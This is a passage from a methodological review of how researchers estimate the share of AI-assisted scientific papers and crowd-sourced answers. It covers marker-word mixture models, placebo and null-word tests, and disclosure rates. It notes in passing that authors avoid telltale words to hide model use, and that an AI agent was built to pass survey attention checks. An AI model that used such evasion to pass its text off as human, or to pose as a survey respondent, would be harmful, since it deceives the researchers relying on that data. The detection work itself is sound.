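Saad and Ting estimate both reference rates in a single model of 207,111 astronomy papers. They count how often 38 marker words appear in each paper relative to its length, not just whether they appear. This matters because a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word even if the author's habits have not changed, and the median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025.

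For a paper written without a model, the expected number of markers is its length multiplied by a human rate, which depends on the subfield and the date. For an assisted paper, the expected number is r times as large, where r is the ratio of the machine rate to the human baseline. Actual counts vary around these values. Saad and Ting describe the variation with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more spread than chance alone would produce, since some authors are fond of "crucial" and others never use it. The probability that a paper contains K markers is then

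P(K) = (1 − β) × NB(K; human count) + β × NB(K; r × human count)

where NB is the negative binomial probability, "human count" is the expected number without AI, and β is the share of papers with AI help. This is a mixture model like the one for peer reviews, but with the number of markers in a paper as the evidence. About 106,000 papers from before 2020 serve as known human texts.

The counts alone can't determine both β and r. Averaged over papers of the same length, the marker rate is 1 + β(r − 1) times the human baseline. If the average is 1.5 times the baseline, a quarter of the papers may contain markers at three times the baseline rate, or half of them at twice the rate, or all of them at 1.5 times the rate.

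In principle, the spread of the counts could distinguish a few heavily marked papers from many lightly marked ones, because the heavily marked papers would produce more very high counts. But human authors already vary a great deal, and the negative binomial distribution only approximates this variation, so a small mismatch in its shape can look like a group of assisted papers. When Saad and Ting ran the model without outside information, they found a large "assisted" group even in counts of neutral words such as "galaxy".

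The outside information comes from 392 papers whose authors state that they used a language model for writing. Saad and Ting searched the full texts for sentences that named a tool, mentioned writing or editing, and said that the authors had used the tool. They had to account for other uses of the tool names, such as the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude. The search found no statements from before 2023, 26 from 2023, 38 from 2024, 153 from 2025, and 175 from the first half of 2026.

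Papers that disclose AI help show how often markers appear in assisted papers. Suppose markers appear at three times the human baseline in these papers and at one and a half times the baseline across all papers. The share with AI help is then (1.5 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 25%. The full model makes this comparison for each quarter. It lets r, the ratio for assisted papers, change over time but keeps it close to the ratio in the papers with disclosures. It doesn't treat the other papers as human-written, because most authors who use AI don't disclose it.

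These papers reflect what authors asked AI to do and how they then changed the output by hand, which machine texts generated from an analyst's prompt do not. Nearly all of the 392 papers give grammar, clarity or language editing as their purpose for using AI. The ratio therefore describes edited papers, which suits an estimand that includes any AI editing.

An estimated 20% of papers had AI help in 2024, 54% in 2025 (95% range 46% to 62%), and 87% in the first half of 2026. In 2025, the estimated share ranged from 44% for papers on instruments to 65% for papers on cosmology.

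### Three baselines and one untested assumption

Those figures are based on the assumption that human use of the marker words kept rising after 2020 at its earlier pace. Saad and Ting repeated the calculation with two other baselines.

| Baseline | Assumed human use of the marker words after 2020 | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Continues its trend from before 2020 | 54% |
| Tracked | Drifts by as much as ten neutral astronomy words did | Between the other two |
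| Frozen | Stays at its 2020 level | About 80% |

The marker words were already becoming more common before 2020. The linear baseline continues that trend, so it attributes part of the later rise to people and gives the lowest estimate of the three baselines. Saad and Ting prefer it because nothing in the earlier data suggests that the drift was about to stop. That is a sensible choice, but they also call it the most conservative, which is true only among these three, since none of them allows for people taking up the marker words faster than before. The published uncertainty of "up to 26 points higher" therefore omits the possibility that the true share could be lower.

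The model also assumes that authors who disclose AI use and authors who don't use markers equally often. If those who disclose use markers twice as often as those who don't, the estimate for 2025 rises by 22 points, because it takes more undisclosed papers to produce the same total number of markers. If they use them half as often, the estimate falls by 4 points. Both are possible, since authors may be more likely to disclose when a model did a lot of the work, or those who disclose may be careful people who also remove the words it overuses.

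A calibration set that relied less on volunteers would make this assumption safer. Cokyasar found 98 articles with a disclosure in a sample of engineering articles, and 79 of them came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. A journal that required every author to say whether they used AI would provide many more known cases from a less selective group, though some authors would still answer falsely.

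Saad and Ting ran most of their other checks with a faster, approximate calculation. With the main settings, it gives 67% for 2025, 13 points more than the 54% from the full calculation, so the results of these checks should be compared with 67%. For example, keeping r constant over time gives 56%, which is a fall of 11 points even though it is 2 points above the main result. A second list of 34 marker words, which they selected themselves from astronomy papers, gives 80%, a rise of 13 points. The changes of 22 and 4 points for disclosing authors are already differences, so they can be applied roughly to the 54%.

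The lowest estimate from any of their variations is 36%, so it is hard to argue that AI help was rare in astronomy papers by 2025. Whether it reached half of them depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

### Marker words that fade

In Saad and Ting's model, the machine rate for the 38 marker words fell from 3.5 times the human baseline in early 2023 to 1.5 times by 2026. An analyst who kept using the 2023 rate would greatly underestimate AI use in later papers. If 87% of papers have AI help and use the markers at 1.5 times the baseline, the average over all papers is about 1.44 times the baseline. Dividing the excess of 0.44 by 2.5, the excess for assisted papers in 2023, gives an estimate of only 17%.

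Even small errors in the machine rate now change the estimate a lot. If assisted papers in 2026 used markers at 1.6 times the baseline instead of 1.5, the estimate would be 73% instead of 87%. In 2023, with a ratio of 3.5 and few assisted papers, an error of the same size would have changed the estimate by less than one percentage point.

The assumed baseline may explain part of the ratio's fall from 3.5 to 1.5. In the main version of the model, the human rate keeps rising after 2020, which lowers the ratio even if assisted prose stays the same. Saad and Ting also report that papers with disclosures in 2026 used the markers at about three times a background rate, apparently the pre-2020 rate. So assisted prose has probably lost less of its distinctive vocabulary than the fall in the ratio suggests.

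The decline of individual words is easier to establish. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word frequencies in about 1.3 million abstracts posted on arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and "pivotal" rose steeply in 2023 and began to fall in April 2024, just after two widely read papers named words of this kind as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which a less cited paper by Geng and Trotta had named at about the same time, kept rising. It is also an ordinary word in science, so it arouses less suspicion.

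Geng and Trotta conclude that authors still used models but had begun to avoid the words best known as signs of AI writing. Other researchers had attributed the fall in these words to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta point out that a new model would have affected the papers later. Authors can easily keep the words out of their text. When Geng and Trotta told a model not to use four of them while revising abstracts, those four became much less common, though they did not disappear.

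The timing is good evidence that authors caused the first drop, but newer models have since changed as well. Geng and colleagues found that "furthermore" rose sharply in abstracts, then fell almost to its earlier trend. Authors had little reason to be embarrassed by such a common word. Most of the models in the experiment strongly favoured it, but the recent GPT-5 nano did not, so the fall more likely came from a change of model. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* gives similar evidence. A Korean model from late 2024 produced the Korean marker words most common in that year's abstracts, even though its developer was not one of the large American companies. This suggests that models of the same generation share a vocabulary, which later models replace.

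The replacement is visible within a single year. Use of Cokyasar's 31 markers peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December. Between the two halves of the year, "showcase" fell by 34%, "additionally" by 28% and "crucial" by 21%, while "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%. The overall fall does not necessarily mean that authors had begun to use AI less, since words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly", kept becoming more common, and words that soften one, such as "may", kept becoming rarer.

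Markers also last longer in some fields than in others. In Hubarava and Ineichen's data, which run to April 2026, "underscore" was rising strongly in medical preprints but showed no clear change of trend in their three arXiv collections. The words "across" and "align" rose in all four collections.

A fading marker does fairly little harm to an excess-word count, because it only lowers the bound. But it can make comparisons between years misleading, since a falling bound can look like falling use. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing new markers for each period.

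Geng and Trotta recommend paying more attention to common words, including those that models use less often than people do. "Is" and "are" kept declining in arXiv abstracts after "delve" began to fall. An author hiding the use of a model can easily delete "delve" but is unlikely to notice that a paragraph contains fewer forms of "to be" than usual. But the frequencies of such words change by small proportions, so the human baseline has to be very accurate.

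### People who adopt the vocabulary of models

The human reference rate may also be changing because people who read a lot of machine prose begin to write like it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found that words favoured by a GPT model became more common in news text in 26 of the 34 languages after ChatGPT's release. Their use rose by 15% on average, while similar baseline words declined slightly. But journalists can use chatbots too, and published text can't show whether a marker word came from a model or from an author who has picked it up.

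Unscripted speech is better evidence, because a speaker has to choose words without a chatbot's help. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and extended their data to April 2026 in a later revision. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous conversation from the audio and kept 824,634 episodes, about 737,000 hours.

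Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other words whose combined frequency closely followed that of "delve" before November 2022. ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids these words, so their combined frequency after that date shows roughly how often people would have said "delve" if its use had continued as before.

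In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" in about 44% more episodes than the control predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%) from 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 rose in frequency relative to their controls and 8 fell. When Yakura and colleagues moved the assumed release date to earlier months, the average effect on these words disappeared.

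They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed any pattern in its vocabulary. This shows that chatbots can influence people's choice of words without their noticing, but the experiment measured the effect within a single session, and it may not last.

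Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found tentative evidence that people are adopting words associated with AI in their own speech. In 22 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts, they compared episodes from before 2022 with episodes from 2023 to 2025. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms hardly changed. The change varied a great deal from word to word, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the increase.

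Their results can be set beside Cokyasar's for engineering abstracts, to compare the change in speech with the change in writing.

| Word | Engineering abstracts, relative to trend | Unscripted podcasts, relative to before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| intricate | 5.8 times | 1.5 times |
| meticulous | 4.1 times | 2.3 times |
| pivotal | 3.8 times | 1.0 times |
| align | 3.7 times | 1.4 times |
| realm | 3.6 times | 0.8 times |
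| showcase | 2.9 times | 1.1 times |

Every word increased far more in writing than in speech. If people adopted these words in their own writing only as much as they did in speech, that could explain only a small part of the increase. The podcast figure for "meticulous" is also unreliable, because it reflects a rise from roughly five uses to a dozen. Still, speech may understate how much people's own writing has changed, since an engineer who reads AI-assisted papers every day could pick up their vocabulary and use it in papers but not in conversation.

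The Korean study also has data that help tell the two explanations apart. In 2026, only 7.3% of abstracts with one of the new marker words contained a traditional Korean verb for "examine", compared with 12.7% of the other abstracts. Someone who picks up new words one at a time has no obvious reason to drop older ones, but a model that rewrites a whole abstract replaces many words at once. An author who has absorbed the whole style could produce the same pattern, so the difference supports AI assistance but doesn't prove it.

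People can also start to use fewer of the words that models favor. After "delve" became notorious, its use fell to 15% below the control in the science and technology podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, and to 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls. Human baselines for different marker words are therefore moving in different directions, and a trend from before 2022 can't predict which way any of them will go.

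### What adoption does to each method

For an excess-word count, people adopting a marker is a more serious problem than the marker fading. When people use a marker more often than the projected baseline allows, the analyst attributes the extra uses to AI, and the result may no longer be a true lower bound. In 2025, Cokyasar's markers appeared at 2.05 times their projected rate, an excess of 105%. If people's own use had risen by 23%, the average rise for the 20 words in podcasts, the excess would shrink to 82% of the projected rate, a reduction of about a fifth. When people avoid a marker, the count underestimates AI use, so the lower bound remains valid.

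The effect is much larger for an estimate like the British one, where nearly every paper would have contained a marker anyway. If marker words occurred independently, a rise of only about 12% over their projected use by authors in the United Kingdom would account for the 28% without any AI help. Authors in China would have to use them almost twice as often as projected to account for the 82%. But some authors rarely use any of the markers, so the increases would need to be larger.

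Human use of marker words may have increased, but the evidence from speech doesn't show this for the words that matter most here. Large marker sets depend heavily on common words such as "these" and "potential", and "potential" became slightly less common in the podcasts studied by Anderson and colleagues. Yakura and colleagues found that the increase was largest for the words ChatGPT favours most and much smaller for the rest. Holzwarth and colleagues expect changes in human vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effects of direct AI editing. That is probably right for China, but for the United Kingdom even a small change could greatly reduce the estimate.

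A mixture model has the same error if its human rates come from older texts. Saad and Ting's disclosed papers don't prevent this, because they show how assisted authors write now, while the rates for unassisted authors still have to be assumed. If everyone has picked up a few marker words, the result looks much like a large number of lightly edited papers, a case that has become harder to identify as r has fallen.

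Words that models underuse may be safer markers here too. Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in speech among the words that ChatGPT uses less than people do. At least in conversation, people seem to pick up the words a model overuses more readily than they drop the words it underuses. If underused words become rarer in writing, it is therefore less likely that people are copying models, though the decline may still be part of an older trend.

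If people adopt words common in AI text, a detector's false-positive rate could also rise. Most of the tests described earlier could not have shown this because they used human texts written before ChatGPT. A detector that uses many features of a text should be less vulnerable than a count of a few words. Estimates based on watermarks are unaffected.

The direct way to measure the human baseline is to collect new texts from people writing without access to a model. Measuring a baseline of 93% to within one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent texts. Nobody could supervise the writing of that many scientific papers, but a company that buys short written answers could have some of its workers write them under observation.

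## Testing an estimate before relying on it

Nobody knows the true AI share of a real collection written after 2022, so an analyst can't check an estimate against it. The analyst can instead run the same method on material with a known answer: texts with a known amount of AI writing, words that models aren't expected to favour, or texts from years before ChatGPT. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so all three are worth running.

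### Known mixtures and injected signals

Analysts usually start with a collection whose AI share they set themselves, as Liang and colleagues did when they mixed human and machine reviews. If realistic machine texts are hard to get, analysts can instead raise the counts of marker words in real human texts, as if a model had edited them.

Saad and Ting tested their model with astronomy papers from before 2020. They kept the real lengths and topics, labelled between 5% and 75% of the papers as assisted, and multiplied the expected number of markers in those papers by a fixed factor. Then they drew new marker counts for the papers and ran the model to see what share it returned.

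When assisted papers used markers at 2.5 times the human rate or more, the model's estimate was within two or three percentage points of the true share, even without any papers known to be assisted. At 1.5 times the human rate, the level the main analysis reaches by 2026, the estimates without such papers were scattered. Adding simulated disclosures at the real disclosure rate brought the average estimate within six points of the true share whenever that share was 15% or more. When the share was near 5%, there were too few disclosures to calibrate the model, but none of the real estimates with such a weak signal is that low.

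This test can catch errors in the calculation and show when the signal is too weak. It can't reveal a wrong baseline, because Saad and Ting gave the model the correct one. They also drew the counts from the distribution the model assumes and raised the frequency of the markers by the same factor in all subfields and periods. If astronomers had started using "crucial" twice as often without AI, the model would still pass this test but overestimate AI use in the real papers.

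Mixing in real machine text is a better test of the machine rate, but the result depends on how the model produced the text. Ahron Lee measured this for *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, which covers 398,296 abstracts published from 2018 to August 2026. Lee had five models produce Korean abstracts in several ways and counted how many contained at least one of 47 marker words. The share was 61% to 70% when the models wrote abstracts of normal length from a title, and 40% to 48% when they rewrote a rough draft. When they only polished human abstracts, the share rose from 24% to between 26% and 35%. A method that did well on mixtures with abstracts written from a title could therefore miss nearly all the polished ones.

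### Null words and document length

Null words, which are not markers of AI writing, test whether an estimate reflects changes in word use unrelated to the words that models tend to overuse. Saad and Ting ran Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator on the full astronomy papers in their sample. With 38 marker words, it gave an AI-assisted share of 47% for 2025, which looks reasonable. With ten ordinary astronomy words, such as "galaxy", "observed" and "redshift", it gave 51%. Fifteen common hedges and intensifiers, such as "considerable" and "typical", gave a similar figure.

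The method also gives an answer of about half of all astronomy papers for words unconnected with AI, such as "galaxy". The 47% is therefore no evidence of AI use in these papers, nor is it evidence that AI use was low.

Saad and Ting attribute the false result to the growth of the median paper from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. Suppose that people use a word once in every 3,000 words on average. The probability that a paper contains it is 1 − exp(−length/3,000), which is 77.7% at 4,500 words and 88.2% at 6,400. With the shorter papers as the baseline, the estimator's formula gives

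(88.2 − 77.7) / (100 − 77.7) = 47%

although nobody has changed how they write.

The real estimator is partly protected against this because it projects a trend instead of keeping the baseline at its 2015 level. If papers had lengthened at a steady pace, the projection would have been slightly too high, because the probability that a paper contains a given word rises more slowly as it nears 100%. So length can explain the 51% only if papers grew faster after 2022 than before, or if something else changed as well. Saad and Ting do have good evidence that length matters, since counting uses per word of text removes most of the excess. By that measure, the neutral words appeared in 2025 and 2026 at 0.98 to 1.08 times their projected rates.

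The 51% can't be applied to biomedicine, because Holzwarth and colleagues studied different papers with a list of 379 markers, ten times as long, and biomedical papers may not have lengthened in the same way. They also applied the estimator to random extracts with a fixed length of 255 words. In extracts from full papers, the estimated AI-assisted share rose from 7% in 2023 to 36% in 2025, so longer papers don't explain the growth in AI use. But they report no null-word test, and lengthening could still have raised their estimate of 89% for whole papers from December 2025. Running neutral words through their released code would show whether it did.

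Saad and Ting's own model also fails this test when it has no disclosed papers to calibrate it. It estimates an AI-assisted share of 57% for the neutral words, with a 95% interval of 53% to 62%, although the true value is zero. The interval is narrow because there are so many papers.

Calibration prevents this false result, but it doesn't produce an estimate of zero. Papers that disclose AI use contain the neutral words at only 1.05 to 1.2 times the usual rate. If these words had become 5% more common overall, the implied AI-assisted share would be 25% (0.05/0.2) using the ratio of 1.2 and 100% (0.05/0.05) using the ratio of 1.05. Saad and Ting therefore report this test as a change in word frequency, not as a share of papers.

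Comparing texts of equal length removes only part of the problem. The average Korean abstract grew by only about 3% between 2022 and 2026, but the number of different words in it rose from 87 to 98, which makes almost any word more likely to appear. Adjusting for this lowers Lee's largest single-word excess for 2026 from 16.1 to 13.8 percentage points. This adjustment is probably too large, because abstracts that models drafted or rewrote had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, so some of the increase is a sign of AI use.

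Null words can't reveal a change that affects only the markers. If people pick up "pivotal" from chatbots and use it in their own writing, the frequency of "galaxy" won't change and the test won't show a problem. Null words may also not be entirely neutral, because a model that edits a paper can change its common words too. Saad and Ting suspect that this explains part of the rise they found in hedges.

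### Placebo years

An analyst can test the baseline on a placebo year, meaning a year before ChatGPT. They fit the trend to a few earlier years, project it to the placebo year, and treat any excess over the projection as error, since there is no AI text that year. The size of the excess shows how far off a projection can be.

Lee did this for 2020, 2021 and 2022, using every run of earlier years that the Korean data allowed, and recorded the style word with the largest false excess each time. When the search covered all style words, the false excess was as high as 6.3 percentage points. Very common words caused most of it. If a word appears in half of all abstracts, a 4% drift in its frequency creates an excess of two percentage points.

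Lee then counted only words that appeared at least 1.5 times as often as projected, which cut the false excess to between 0.1 and 2.2 points. The last column below shows the results of the same rule for the years after ChatGPT.

| Years projected ahead | Largest false excess, all style words | Largest false excess, words at 1.5 times or more | Excess after ChatGPT, words at 1.5 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
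| 1 | 1.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points (2023) |
| 2 | 3.7 points | 1.5 points | 3.5 points (2024) |
| 3 | 5.5 points | 1.8 points | 10.5 points (2025) |
| 4 | 6.3 points | 2.2 points | 16.1 points (2026) |

The excess for 2023 is no larger than the method's ordinary error, while the excess for 2026 is about seven times that error. The error grows as the method projects further ahead, so a placebo test one year ahead is weak evidence of how accurate a four-year projection is. Lee could not test the exact projection behind the 2026 result, which projects four years ahead from five years of data, because the data begin in 2017. The 2.2-point figure comes from a trend fitted to only two years, which should be less reliable than one fitted to five.

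Placebo years also catch mistakes in preparing the data. In Lee's first run, "conclusion and suggestions" appeared in a year before ChatGPT 33 times as often as projected. Some journals had begun printing section headings inside their abstracts, so Lee removed the headings and started again.

For Vietnamese abstracts, the test showed that the data could not support an estimate. In 2025, the Vietnamese word for "emphasize" appeared 11 times as often as projected, an excess of 3.7 points. But the phrase for "this article" already had a false excess of 9.1 points in 2022, before AI could have had any effect. Lee therefore gives no AI share for Vietnamese.

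Cokyasar also ran a placebo test, using false release dates for ChatGPT. No placebo test can detect a change in human writing that began after 2022, because every placebo year is earlier than that.

### Other explanations for the rise

An excess well above the placebo level shows that writing has changed since 2022, but the cause could still be something other than AI. To test whether models produce the words that rose, Lee generated 1,437 Korean abstracts using sixteen combinations of model and instructions. The Korean verb for "suggest" appeared in 27% to 41% of the normal-length abstracts that models wrote from a title, and in 22% of a sample of real abstracts from 2026. A plain verb meaning "look into" fell from 7% of real abstracts in 2019 to 1% in 2026, and the models hardly ever used it. AI writing would cause both the rise in "suggest" and the fall in "look into".

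The generated abstracts don't explain the rise of "structural". The word appeared in about 15% of real abstracts in 2026, when the earlier trend implied 2.5%, but in at most 6% of the abstracts generated by any combination of model and instructions. Authors may have used other tools or started using the word more themselves. Its excess of 12.6 points is the third largest in the study and far above the placebo level, so without the generated abstracts for comparison, it would have looked like strong evidence of AI use.

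Changes in research topics could also explain some of the rise. Lee paired 2026 abstracts with the most similarly titled earlier abstracts from the same journal. At least one of the 47 markers appeared in 60.1% of the 2026 abstracts and 26.0% of their partners. This difference of 34.1 points is almost the same as without pairing, which suggests that new topics explain little of the rise. However, many of the paired titles were not very similar, so this is a weak control for topic.

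### Results from 16% to 97% for the same abstracts

Lee also estimated AI use in the 2026 abstracts by several methods. All require a correct baseline and assume that AI caused the excess, but they differ in what they assume about AI-assisted abstracts.

| Method | Further assumption about assisted abstracts | AI-assisted share, January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of one word, "suggest" | None | At least 16% |
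| Excess of a set of 47 words | None | At least 33% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator, 114 words | Nearly all contain at least one of the words | 72% |
| Set of 47 words, drafting scenario | 61% to 70% contain at least one of the words | 77% to 97% |

The 95% interval is 31% to 35% for the second row and 69% to 75% for the third. Each interval reflects only random error within one method, so neither shows how much the methods' estimates differ.

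The results don't contradict one another, because the first two are lower bounds. In the last row, Lee divides the excess of 33 points by the gap between the machine rate and the human baseline of 27%. A machine rate of 70% gives 33/(70 − 27) = 77%, and a rate of 61% gives 33/(61 − 27) = 97%. Each machine rate comes from only 60 to 100 abstracts, and allowing for these small samples widens the range to between 58% and more than 100%.

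The scenario also assumes that models wrote every assisted abstract from a title, which most authors surely don't do. But light polishing doesn't fit the data either. At most 35% of the polished abstracts contained one of the 47 words, so polishing every abstract in 2026 could not have raised the share to the observed 60%. Authors must have used models more heavily, or used models or prompts that add more of these words, unless people have also begun to use the words more themselves.

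Chance can inflate the result from Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator if the analyst keeps the set of words that gives the highest share. Lee got 72% by choosing the set on half of the journals and measuring on the other half, and 81% by using the same half for both. Part of the difference may come from how the journals were divided, and the effect is probably smaller in the biomedical study, which had several times as many papers a year.

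Lee ran this estimator on placebo years too. Under the usual rule for choosing words, it found no markers in nine of ten tests and gave a false share of 0.6% in the other. Under a looser rule, the false shares ranged from −1.4% to 7.1%. The estimate for 2024 was only 9.3%, so Lee doesn't treat it as evidence of how common AI use was that year.

Repeating the method also exposed the error in the variance formula that Holzwarth and colleagues printed. For an observed share q and a baseline p, the correct formula is

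Var(β) = [1/(1 − p)]² × Var(q) + [(1 − q)/(1 − p)²]² × Var(p)

The printed version omits the squares and gives the second bracket a minus sign. For the word "these" in December 2025, it produces an impossible negative variance when the sample exceeds 9,448 papers. The released code contains the squares, and Lee used it to reproduce the published 25% for "these", so the published standard errors are unaffected.

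Lee's study also calls for some caution. It is a working paper by one author who doesn't write code, and language models wrote all of its code and English text under Lee's direction. Lee has released the code and word counts, so others can check the calculations.

### The objection that word counts are not calibrated

The wide range of results supports an objection by Topaz and Bahl, described in the Korean study. They argue that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of prevalence (one where a result of 30% means the true share is about 30%), and that researchers should not use it to infer what determines AI use.

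Lee agrees that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure. The reply is to report the lower bound as the main result because it needs no machine rate, measure the bound's error on placebo years, and present the higher figures as scenarios. This is a good answer for the overall level, but the bound still assumes that the baseline is correct and that AI caused the excess.

The lower bound is weaker evidence about what determines AI use, because it can't rank groups. Suppose that 40% of abstracts in each of two fields are AI-assisted. If models add "suggest" to half of the assisted abstracts in one field and a quarter in the other, the excess will be 20 points in the first and 10 in the second. In Lee's data, the lower bound for 2026 is 26% in business and economics and 16% in engineering and computing. That could reflect a difference in AI use, or engineers may have less need for the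 word.

### Researcher surveys

A survey doesn't depend on word counts, so it can reveal errors that all the tests above would miss. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used models for help with writing, which roughly agrees with Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of 77% for that year.

Surveys differ so much that an analyst can often find one that agrees with the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues list several from the first half of 2024 that asked about using AI for proofreading, editing or revision. Use was reported by 8% of 226 medical researchers, 17% of 2,021 researchers found through the database Scopus, and 38% of another group of 1,043. The samples and questions differed, and some people may not admit to using AI.

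Even a perfect survey would count people instead of papers, so the same survey result is compatible with very different shares of AI-assisted papers. Suppose that 70% of researchers use a model for half of their papers. If each paper has one author, 35% of papers will be AI-assisted. If each has four authors who decide independently, the share will be 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%. A survey could still reveal a large error, such as an estimate of 80% in a field where hardly anyone has tried a model.

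### Disclosures

Disclosures can be counted by paper, and a truthful one proves that an author used AI. The share of papers with a disclosure is therefore a lower bound on AI use, but it can be far below the true share. Saad and Ting found disclosures in 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 but estimated that 54% had AI help, or about one disclosure for every 66 assisted papers.

The ratio is uncertain because the search may have missed some disclosures. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which the search had found no disclosure, and they found none either. This rules out a miss rate above about 2% of papers, but 2% is still more than twice the disclosure rate they measured. If the search had missed that many, the true disclosure rate would be about 2.8% and the ratio about one in 19, so most AI use would still be undisclosed.

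A search can also count too many papers. Saad and Ting read all 546 statements their search had found and removed 33. In 13 of these, the authors said they had not used AI, and most of the others discussed language models as a research topic.

Disclosure rates vary widely. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) describes research at Peking University that found disclosures in only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, although 70% of journals had clear rules on AI use. Cokyasar found disclosures in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025. The way authors are asked probably explains some of the variation, since most of the engineering disclosures came from Elsevier, which has a separate declaration.

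The Peking University researchers also estimate that about one in 40 papers suspected of AI use disclosed it. Neither this ratio nor the one for astronomy can confirm a prevalence estimate, because each was calculated from such an estimate. If the estimated prevalence is twice the true figure, under-reporting will also look twice as large as it is. If the disclosure rate and the estimated prevalence cover the same papers and the same kinds of AI use, a disclosure rate above the estimated prevalence would show that at least one of the two figures is wrong.

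### Checklist for reading a published figure

1. Find out what the percentage counts, such as papers with any AI editing or sentences written by AI, and whether it is an estimate or a lower bound.
2. Look for the result on null words in the same texts. If it is close to the result on marker words, disregard the figure.
3. Look for placebo years at least as far from the baseline years as the year of the estimate.
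4. Check whether the documents have become longer. If they have, prefer counts per word or extracts of equal length.
5. See how the researchers produced their machine texts, and whether authors are likely to have used AI in that way.
6. Check whether the researchers chose the marker words and settings on the same texts that they measured.
7. Compare the published interval with how far the figure moves under another reasonable baseline. If the figure moves further than the interval allows, use the wider range.

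## Measuring AI use among data labellers and survey respondents

AI developers pay people to label text and images and to choose the better of two answers from a model. They use these judgements to train new models and evaluate existing ones. Many labellers are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Social scientists recruit survey respondents through the same platforms.

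Labellers' judgements are valuable because they come from separate people. Three people who independently call a comment toxic probably haven't all made the same mistake, but if they all copied the label from one chatbot, the buyer has paid for three judgements and received only one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, consider this problem most worrying for subjective tasks such as stating preferences, where the buyer wants to know what people think.

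### Written tasks

The best-known estimate for crowd work is that 33% to 46% of workers used a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 MTurk workers to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT and summaries ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) at a probability threshold of 50% and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The range reflects only this choice of threshold. The 95% intervals around the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

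Keystroke records gave some support for the classifier. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of them. But a classifier that wrongly flags 45% of human summaries would also flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated the AI-generated share at 33% by counting the texts their classifier flagged, and at 35% after correcting for its errors. Later that month they tested several deterrents on another 720 workers. The estimated share was 28% with no deterrent and 16% when they asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to paste into a chatbot.

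Estimates from 2025 differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey on drones and privacy and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected AI use by anyone who copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 19%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 submitted answers that their keystrokes could not account for, which suggests they had help from AI or another person.

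The estimates of AI use, about a third in 2023 and 8% or 9% in 2025, come from different tasks and methods, so the drop doesn't show that Prolific workers stopped using chatbots. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious, and a model can do it easily, whereas a survey asks for short opinions. Copy-and-paste records also miss anyone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and retypes it.

Some of the suspected AI use on MTurk may have been older kinds of fraud or carelessness. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so they may have been working together. The survey also included a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly. Across both platforms, only 67% of suspected model users got it right, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a model for the written answers and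 clicked carelessly through the rest. The share of a pool's written answers that come from AI is therefore a poor guide to the share of its multiple-choice answers that do.

### AI agents in online surveys

An AI agent can also complete a whole survey without a person reading the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. This result doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys.

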